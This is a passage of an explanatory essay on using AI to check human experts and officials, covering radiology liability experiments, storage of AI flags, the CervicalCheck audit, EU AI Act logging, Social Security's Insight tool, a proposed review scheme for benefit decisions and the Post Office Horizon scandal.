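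How the radiologist works also matters to jurors. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old emergency patient. The AI correctly flagged the patient's CT scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a drug that can worsen bleeding. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care. Penn State reports that only 53% thought so when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag.

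Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output also lets a hospital record a radiologist's unaided judgment, so the same procedure could help to measure errors and to defend radiologists in court. However, the radiologist in the second version looked at the scan twice, and jurors may have given credit for the extra effort, not for the independent first reading. The procedure also takes longer, as the NHS pathologists found with prostate biopsies.

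Jurors seem to react similarly to advice about treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient was harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) summarise the American evidence as showing that jurors are more likely to blame physicians who reject an AI's advice.

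Reading a short description is very different from hearing expert witnesses and arguing with other jurors, so the percentages may not hold in real trials. But lawyers settle cases partly by guessing what a jury would do, so even a rough idea of jurors' reactions can affect how hospitals treat their logs.

### The argument over mammography marks

Radiologists have argued for over 20 years about whether to store the marks that computer-aided detection (CAD), an older type of software, puts on suspicious areas of mammograms. They mostly threw the marks away. In AuntMinnie's *CAD marks* (2005), an engineer at one manufacturer estimated that radiologists had discarded more than 8 million sets. Mezrich and Siegel (2013) surveyed 45 people, mainly breast radiologists, for *Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography*. Only 24.4% routinely archived the marks, and 82.2% worried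 that archiving them could lead to more lawsuits or greater liability.

Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who often wrote about malpractice, saw no obligation to keep the CAD marks. He told AuntMinnie that if CAD marks an area where cancer later develops, a jury will assume the radiologist was wrong. Thomas Greeson, a healthcare lawyer, added that CAD is inconsistent. A radiologist might run the same film through the software several times and get a particular mark only once. If she kept that printout, she could not prove years later that the mark had been a fluke.

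Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had testified as an expert witness, thought a missing record would look worse than a damaging one because it suggests that the radiologist is hiding something. A stored record might show that the software had missed the cancer too. R. James Brenner, then president of the Society of Breast Imaging, warned that if a radiologist discarded the software's marks, a patient's lawyer could accuse the radiologist of spoliation, the destruction of evidence.

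Greeson's point about inconsistency is, if anything, a reason to keep the marks, because if the software can't reproduce its own output, only a stored copy can show which marks the radiologist saw.

Deleting the marks may not keep software results out of court, either. In the Ohio case *Gray v. Fairview General Hospital*, the defence's expert ran CAD on the mammogram for the trial. The software did not mark the cancer, and the jury found that the patient's side had not proved negligence. In 2004, an appeals court ruled that such evidence was not hearsay. A patient's lawyer could try the same thing with a newer program that does find the cancer.

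In Ridley's *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* (2015), Berlin calls it inconceivable that a judge would allow this, because the legal test is what was reasonable when the radiologist read the mammogram. He is right about the test, but the Ohio jury had already seen a computer analysis that did not exist at the time of the reading.

Berlin also compared a CAD mark to an informal chat with a colleague, which is not part of the medical record. Mezrich and Siegel replied that radiologists charge for CAD, about $12 per mammogram in many places, but not for informal chats. Their argument is stronger, because it is hard to justify billing a patient for a second opinion and then treating it as too casual to keep.

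Storing the marks may also affect what radiologists decide. In Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues' *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), radiologists read 90 chest X-rays several times and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. The researchers showed them fake AI results and made 12 of these wrong. The table covers eight X-rays that the fake results labeled abnormal, although the patients did not have cancer.

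| What radiologists believed | Recommended an unnecessary scan |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | 51.4% |
| The hospital would delete the AI's results | 80.5% |
| The hospital would keep the AI's results | 86.0% |

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels safer if a disagreement would go on record. The evidence is thin, because the analysis includes only five radiologists with eight X-rays each, and the difference between deleting and keeping the results is about two readings out of 40. But nobody could sue these radiologists, so the pressure to agree may be stronger in a real hospital. If it is, a stored log will contain fewer disagreements partly because radiologists go along with the AI's mistakes.

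### Current guidance on storage

Radiologists' professional bodies now favour recording disagreements with AI. The American College of Radiology (2026) announced that its council had approved its first guidelines on AI in imaging. The draft sent to the council, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends that practices log when radiologists accept, reject or override the AI's output. Each practice would follow its own policy on how long to keep the AI's results. The draft also advises against permanently storing output that no radiologist has considered during normal reporting, which would seem to include output from shadow mode.

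In what appears to be an earlier draft, the American College of Radiology suggested that practices could use override rates to identify people who need more training. The later draft describes the log as a tool for peer learning and quality improvement, which radiologists may find less threatening.

The College also runs a registry, Assess-AI, which collects anonymised data from many sites and compares the AI's output with findings that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. The registry is meant to monitor the AI, so a bleed that only the AI found would look like the AI's mistake until the hospital investigated the case.

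In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), Britain's Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to track how often AI and humans disagree and, where possible, to check the AI against biopsies or patients' outcomes. The College's draft guidance, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, would have hospitals store the AI's findings in the same systems as their images and reports. It also says that radiologists remain legally responsible for their readings whether or not they used AI. A radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag could therefore be held responsible, and the hospital would have the flag on file. The College has called for a national discussion of liability when AI is involved.

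### Telling the patient

A hospital that confirms a mistake may have to tell the patient, even if nobody has sued. Healthcare providers in England have had a legal duty of candour since 2014. If something unexpected goes wrong in a patient's care and causes serious enough harm, they must explain what happened and apologise.

An AI flag does not trigger this duty by itself, because it may well be false. But if a panel confirms that a radiologist missed a cancer and that the delay harmed the patient, the hospital probably has to disclose the error. It might not have to disclose a missed bleed that was small and healed without treatment, like some of those in Berlin. A hospital that wants to avoid disclosing errors therefore has a reason to leave disagreements between the AI and its radiologists unresolved.

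### CervicalCheck

Ireland's national cervical screening programme, CervicalCheck, did a similar check without AI. It re-examined old smears from women who had since developed cervical cancer, but most of the women did not learn the results when they became available. The audit became a national scandal in 2018, after one of the women, Vicky Phelan, took her case to court.

The government asked Gabriel Scally, a public health doctor, to investigate. His *Scoping Inquiry into the CervicalCheck Screening Programme* (2018) reports that he could not find a complete set of the audit's results. Of 300 women whose cases the programme had selected in 2015, 234 needed a review of their smears, and results were available for 190. In 120 of those cases (63%), the reviewers' diagnosis would have led to a referral for a closer examination of the cervix. CervicalCheck thought 62 of the 120 errors might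 have affected the woman's treatment, because her smear predated her diagnosis by more than 18 months. Scally found this cut-off hard to justify, since a tumour can grow considerably in 18 months.

Every woman in the audit had cancer, so the 63% is not a miss rate for smears in general. Hindsight may also have made the reviewers too quick to see abnormal cells. When pathologists from the laboratories met external reviewers in 2017 to discuss 24 of the cases, they disagreed with the audit's recorded diagnosis in 11 and could not agree on a twelfth. In an English audit of 8,784 women with cervical cancer, the reviewers' diagnosis had also differed from the original in about four of every ten slides.

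Scally found the quality management at the laboratories then in use satisfactory, and their performance acceptable by the standards of their own countries. He mainly criticised how the health service had run the audit and handled its results. Nobody had told the laboratories how to review the slides, so each did it differently. At Quest, an American laboratory company, two senior staff tried to work at normal screening speed. At a Dublin hospital, staff mixed the slides into routine work where possible, though reviewers might recognise them by their unusual slide numbers.

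The health service's disclosure policy said that patients "must be informed" of an incident, but a few paragraphs later it let doctors decide not to tell them. According to the Government of Ireland, Scally concluded that CervicalCheck had genuinely wanted to offer women the results, but that there seemed to be no system for checking whether they received them. Quest's staff had understood the audit to be educational, and the company objected strongly when CervicalCheck moved to release the findings in 2016. The dispute went to lawyers.

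The Irish Times' *Gabriel Scally* reports that the CervicalCheck affair involved 221 women, 18 of whom had died by the time Scally's report came out. Scally blamed a failure of the whole system and found no evidence of a cover-up. But the disclosures did further harm. In The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck* (2022), he says that some doctors told women and families about the "ill-designed audit" in ways that were "at times obstructive and callous".

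Scally recommended that audits continue, with a common design and at least two patient advocates helping to oversee them. One person quoted in his report feared that the furore would deter the health service from doing more audits. In 2023, Ireland instead began offering a personal review, on request, to women who had a screening test in the ten years before their diagnosis. According to the National Screening Service's *Implementation of the Colposcopy Staff Experience of the 2018 Cervical Cancer Audit* (2025), external experts re-examine the woman's slides, she meets the review team and receives its report, and the process takes about 18 months.

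These reviews, which replaced the audit after the scandal, are much better for women who want the truth about their own care, but they can't show how often laboratories are wrong. Women who ask for a review may be the ones with the most reason to suspect a mistake, so the share of reviews that find one could be far above the rate for all women with cervical cancer.

### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

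The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they run. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The Act also requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

The EU has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and the administration of justice, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

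Even then, the logs may not be enough to measure experts' errors. They are meant to trace what the AI system did and identify risks, so the Act does not require a hospital to record the radiologist's unaided reading or how sure she was. Six months is also too short for many missed cancers to be found. In the Swedish screening trial, researchers counted interval cancers for two years. Rules on medical records may require hospitals to keep some of the AI's output for longer.

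The Act also limits how employers can use AI to judge their staff. It classes systems designed to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, and the rules for AI in employment start in December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). Employers will have to tell workers before using such a system on them. A program that reads X-rays does not normally fall into this category, but it might if a hospital also used it to rank its radiologists, as Penda's managers ranked clinicians by their unresolved alerts.

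EU data protection law also prohibits organisations, with some exceptions, from relying on automation alone to make decisions that seriously affect someone. A hospital therefore could not normally let software suspend a radiologist for having too many overrides. A manager could still suspend the radiologist after looking at the log, but could easily mistake bad luck for a lack of skill.

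## What follows for using AI to oversee human decision makers?

Radiology suits this kind of check unusually well. A radiologist reads thousands of similar scans, the images stay on file, and a biopsy or later scan often shows whether she was right. Few decisions by officials or executives meet all these conditions.

### Which decisions an AI could check

An official who checks whether claimants' incomes are below a legal limit makes the same judgment many times a week, and tax records can later show whether she was right. Judgments about whether someone is too disabled to work are harder to check. At the US Social Security Administration, about 1,500 judges hear disability appeals. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, report wide disparities between these judges and say that the accuracy of their decisions is hard to verify. The agency can count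 how often reviewers send a judge's decisions back, but the count depends partly on the reviewers.

| Decision | How often one person makes it | What could settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is this claimant's income below the limit? | Many times a week | Tax and payroll records |
| Is this claimant too disabled to work? | Hundreds of times a year | Other trained reviewers, who may disagree |
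| Should the company buy its rival? | A few times in a career | Nothing, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise |

A second assessor can change how officials work even without a perfect standard for judging them. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a randomised trial among food inspectors in the county that includes Seattle. For 16 weeks, half of the inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague, and the two scored the same kitchens independently. In data on more than 28,000 inspections, peer review raised the number of violations detected by 17% to 19%, and inspectors became more consistent with one another. They may have become stricter without becoming more accurate. One inspector told Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, that they had thought they knew the health code, and that comparing assessments was a "wake-up call". This hints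 at overconfidence, but it is only one inspector's remark.

Rare decisions provide too little data to judge overconfidence reliably. Suppose an executive is 90% sure that each of five acquisitions will succeed, and only three do. She may be overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated executive would do at least that badly about 8% of the time.

Other decisions depend on values. A minister who closes a rural hospital to pay for a better one in the city may have correctly predicted the effects on both groups of patients. An AI that recommends keeping the rural hospital open may only be giving more weight to rural patients. Strategic decisions are also hard to assess. If a negotiator makes a threat and the other side gives in, nobody can tell whether it would have given in without the threat. The negotiator also has a reason to overstate her confidence if her opponents might see the record.

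Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that algorithms may suit pure predictions but not decisions that balance a prediction against other aims. An agency could use this distinction to check the predictions within a large decision. Officials who approve railways could state how likely each one is to open on time and within budget. After enough projects, their department could measure how well calibrated these forecasts were, even if nobody could score the decisions to build.

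### Software that checks benefit judges

The Social Security Administration already uses a program called Insight to check the text of disability benefit decisions for about 30 kinds of problem, mainly contradictions and departures from the agency's policy. Insight doesn't assess whether the claimant can work, so a decision with no flags may still be wrong.

A 2019 audit of Insight by the SSA Office of the Inspector General describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases. Analysts who review judges' decisions recorded 0.9 errors per case with Insight and 0.7 without it. Senior reviewers returned 12.6% of cases for more work when the analysts had used Insight and 21.5% when the analysts hadn't. Analysts chose whether to use Insight, so the more careful ones may have used it more.

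The auditors also found that the agency had stopped tracking these results after five months. It had recorded too little data to show whether Insight reduced the number of decisions that reviewers sent back to judges. The agency agreed to develop better measures and has since done so.

Insight can't show whether the judges are overconfident, because it analyzes only their decisions. According to Glaze and colleagues, staff found that nearly all errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually produced an acceptable result. A judge may trust a shortcut too much, or she may know that it sometimes fails and use it anyway because she has too many cases.

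An agency can discover a high error rate without AI. The Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases* describes a 2026 audit of cases in which the same agency had considered penalising people. The auditors found errors by staff or computer systems in 168 of 225 cases. They divided the cases into groups before sampling them, so the error rate for all such cases may differ from this 75%. AI's main advantage is that it can check every case and direct reviewers to the most likely errors.

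### A scheme for permits or benefits

An agency that decides on permits or benefits could measure both error and overconfidence in this way:

| Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The official records her decision, and how likely it is to be right, before she sees the AI's answer | The AI influences the judgment that the agency wants to measure |
| Reviewers examine every disagreement and a random sample of agreements | Mistakes that the official and the AI share go uncounted |
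| Reviewers don't know what the official or the AI decided | Reviewers favour a colleague or defer to the AI |
| The agency reports results for whole offices first | Chance makes some officials look careless |
| It reports on an individual only after enough cases, and she has a right of reply | Managers blame her for bad luck, or for using information that isn't on file |
| It publishes the AI's errors alongside the officials' | Readers assume that every disagreement is the official's mistake |

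Suppose 100 officials each grant or refuse 600 claims a year. The AI disagrees with 3,000 of their 60,000 decisions, and reviewers find that the official was wrong in 900 of these. The reviewers also examine 1,200 of the 57,000 decisions the AI agreed with and find 24 mistakes, or 2%. That suggests about 1,140 mistakes among all 57,000.

| | Cases | Official wrong | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 |
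| Agreements (estimated) | 57,000 | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| Total | 60,000 | 2,040 (3.4%) | 3,240 (5.4%) |

If reviewers had examined only the disagreements, they would have found fewer than half of the officials' mistakes. The estimate of 1,140 is rough, because 24 mistakes in a sample of 1,200 are consistent with about 730 to 1,700 in the whole group.

The AI in this example is less accurate than the officials, and 70% of its disagreements with them are false alarms. But it still leads reviewers to 900 claims that officials decided wrongly, which the agency can then correct.

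The reviewers would examine 4,200 cases, or 7% of the total. Review on this scale has a precedent. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) describes a US board for veterans' appeals where staff lawyers reviewed a random 5% to 10% of draft decisions for nearly 15 years.

To measure calibration, the agency has to correct for how it chose the cases. It should count each sampled agreement 47.5 times, since the 1,200 in the sample represent 57,000. Suppose the officials said they were 97% sure of every decision and were right 96.6% of the time, so they were well calibrated. In the 4,200 cases that reviewers examined, they were right only 78% of the time, because most of those cases were disputed. Comparing 97% with 78% without the correction would wrongly make the officials look badly overconfident.

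The agency also has to tell officials what "right" means, for example that a reviewer who follows the agency's rules would reach the same decision. Without a definition, one official might rate the chance that her decision would survive an appeal, while another rates how deserving the claimant is. Two reviewers should examine some of the same cases independently. If they often disagree, some of the officials' apparent mistakes are differences of opinion.

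Results for individual officials take longer. In the example, reviewers find an average of nine mistakes per official among the year's disagreements. Even if all 100 officials were equally accurate, about four of them would have 15 or more by chance, and about two would have three or fewer. The agency would need several years of cases to distinguish most officials by accuracy, and it should assign claims at random so that no official gets more than her share of hard ones.

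The right of reply lets an official explain what the file leaves out. She may have refused a building permit because of something she saw at the site. At the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, staff often had good reasons to reject the tool's faulty scores, partly because they had heard the calls.

The agency should also count wrong grants and wrong refusals separately, because officials who know that someone will check them may make fewer errors of one kind but more of the other, as the tennis officials seem to have done.

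### An overconfident checker

The AI may be overconfident too. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0 (2026), a test of 16 AI models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 0 to 4, or answered "I don't know". A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number of points, and "I don't know" scored zero.

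Each case is worth up to 10 points. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The radiologists' score is not especially high, since someone who answered every case with full confidence and got 75% right would score about 1,000.

A low score doesn't prove overconfidence, because the score combines accuracy and confidence. The breakdown of answers is better evidence. Several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists, but it did not have the highest combined score. Models built for medicine attempted almost every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

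Results like these go out of date quickly. In the first version of the test, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), four radiologists averaged 83% on 50 cases, and the best model, GPT-5, got 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini. Companies have released stronger models since the RadLE 2.0 scores came out, so the radiologists may no longer be ahead. An agency should test its own AI on its own cases and retest it whenever the model changes.

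Under the scheme above, an overconfident AI would waste reviewers' time but wouldn't sway their verdicts, because they don't see its answer or its confidence. It would do more damage if the agency reviewed only the disagreements in which the AI was very sure of itself. Reviewers would then never see the mistakes the AI had doubts about.

An agency should give its officials the same test it gives the AI. The Israeli news article *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Guetta, 2026) describes a study in which professionals correctly diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays but remained very confident. Hard cases make even reasonable people look overconfident, so the test should use an ordinary mix of cases.

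The scoring rule affects how honestly people report their confidence. Suppose a test awards or deducts one point for each level of confidence. An official who is 60% sure of an answer should claim to be certain, because she will win the maximum more often than she loses it. The Brier score, for which lower is better, removes this incentive. If she really has a 60% chance of being right, her expected scores are:

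Says 60%: 0.6 × (0.4)² + 0.4 × (0.6)² = 0.24

Says 100%: 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40

She therefore does best by reporting her true confidence.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Another danger is that managers and courts will believe a computer's record over a person. A British example involved accounting software rather than AI. The Post Office used a Fujitsu system called Horizon to keep the accounts of branches run by subpostmasters. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that Horizon made it look as if money was missing, and that between 1999 and 2015 courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters of stealing.

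*Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) reports that the accusations against subpostmasters rested on computer evidence "known to be flawed". Many subpostmasters went to prison, and others went bankrupt or became homeless. English courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters could rarely find such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults.

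Correcting such mistakes can take decades. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports delays in reviewing about 100 benefit-fraud prosecutions that a government department brought against subpostmasters with the Post Office's support.

A log of disagreements with an AI could do similar harm if a disciplinary panel saw only an official's disagreements and not how often the AI was wrong. In the example above, the AI was wrong in 70% of the disagreements. An official accused of carelessness should be able to see that figure and similar cases where the AI was wrong. Subpostmasters would have had a much better defence if they had had the same access to information about Horizon's faults.

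Blinded reviewers would have needed evidence independent of Horizon's accounts, such as bank records or a count of the cash, to protect the subpostmasters. Reviewers of benefit claims likewise need the original documents, because the AI's summary could repeat the error they are meant to find.

### Who controls the checker

Whoever sets up the AI decides which mistakes it looks for and how readily it flags them. A minister who wanted to cut spending could have it check only decisions to grant benefits. Officials would soon learn that they could get into trouble for wrongly granting benefits but not for wrongly refusing them.

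By 2019, the Social Security Administration had an imbalance of this kind, though perhaps for innocent reasons. Staff who drafted judges' decisions had to use Insight for full awards but not for denials. There is a case for checking awards more closely, because claimants can appeal a denial but nobody is likely to appeal a mistaken award. The agency also planned to use Insight more widely.

The auditors found a less visible problem with who decided what counted as an error. Insight's developers worked in the appeals office, which had never asked the agency's policy department whether the flags matched agency policy. A judge could therefore have received a flag for a decision that the policy department considered correct.

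An agency could reduce these risks by giving an independent auditor control of the log, the choice of cases and the AI's settings. The auditor would record every change to the settings and stop managers from searching the log for mistakes by someone they wanted to dismiss. Officials and claimants could help define what counts as an error, much as Scally wanted patient advocates to help oversee cervical screening audits in Ireland.

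The public could also have a say before the agency buys the software. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the City Council's approval before using it. The same procedure could apply to software that monitors officials. EU rules will classify AI that evaluates workers as high-risk but leave most decisions about its use to the employer.

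These measures make abuse harder to hide, but a government determined to control its officials could appoint a compliant auditor. Outside researchers should therefore be able to repeat the auditor's analysis on anonymised records. Even then, a fair and accurate checker can help enforce a bad policy. If the rules for a benefit are cruel, officials who make fewer mistakes will apply them more consistently.

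### Laws that rely on human oversight

Many laws treat a human decision maker as a safeguard against a faulty algorithm. Green examined 41 such laws, policies and other official documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that most evidence shows people can't do what these policies require. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, and neither training nor explanations of the algorithm reliably fix this. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Some of his evidence comes from experiments with members of the public, who may be worse at judging an algorithm's advice than experienced officials. He acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors.

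Green's second objection is that human oversight protects the people who chose the algorithm from blame. After a false facial recognition match led to a man's wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied the system were more responsible than the officers who used it.

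Measurements of human error can show whether this safeguard works. When a decision is yes or no, every override either corrects an error or introduces one, so oversight reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the benefits example, the officials were right in 2,100 of the 3,000 disagreements. If they had overridden the AI in all 3,000 cases, the error rate would have fallen from the AI's 5.4% to their own 3.4%. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues made outcomes worse by overriding their algorithm, yet they would satisfy a law requiring human oversight just as the officials would.

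A high human error rate doesn't by itself justify handing decisions to an algorithm, because the algorithm may make more mistakes, as it does in the example. Green would also keep people in charge of decisions that need a lot of discretion, even if the algorithm is trustworthy. An agency that published only its officials' mistakes could make automation look better than it is.

The calculation for the benefits officials uses decisions they made before seeing the AI's answer. They might have disagreed with it less often if they had seen it first. In the experiment with AI-generated lists of diagnoses, physicians usually failed to notice when the correct one was missing. An agency could test whether seeing the answer first matters by having officials decide first in a random half of cases and see the AI's answer first in the other half. Green would require agencies to test human oversight before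 they adopt an algorithm, publish the evidence, and keep monitoring overrides afterwards.
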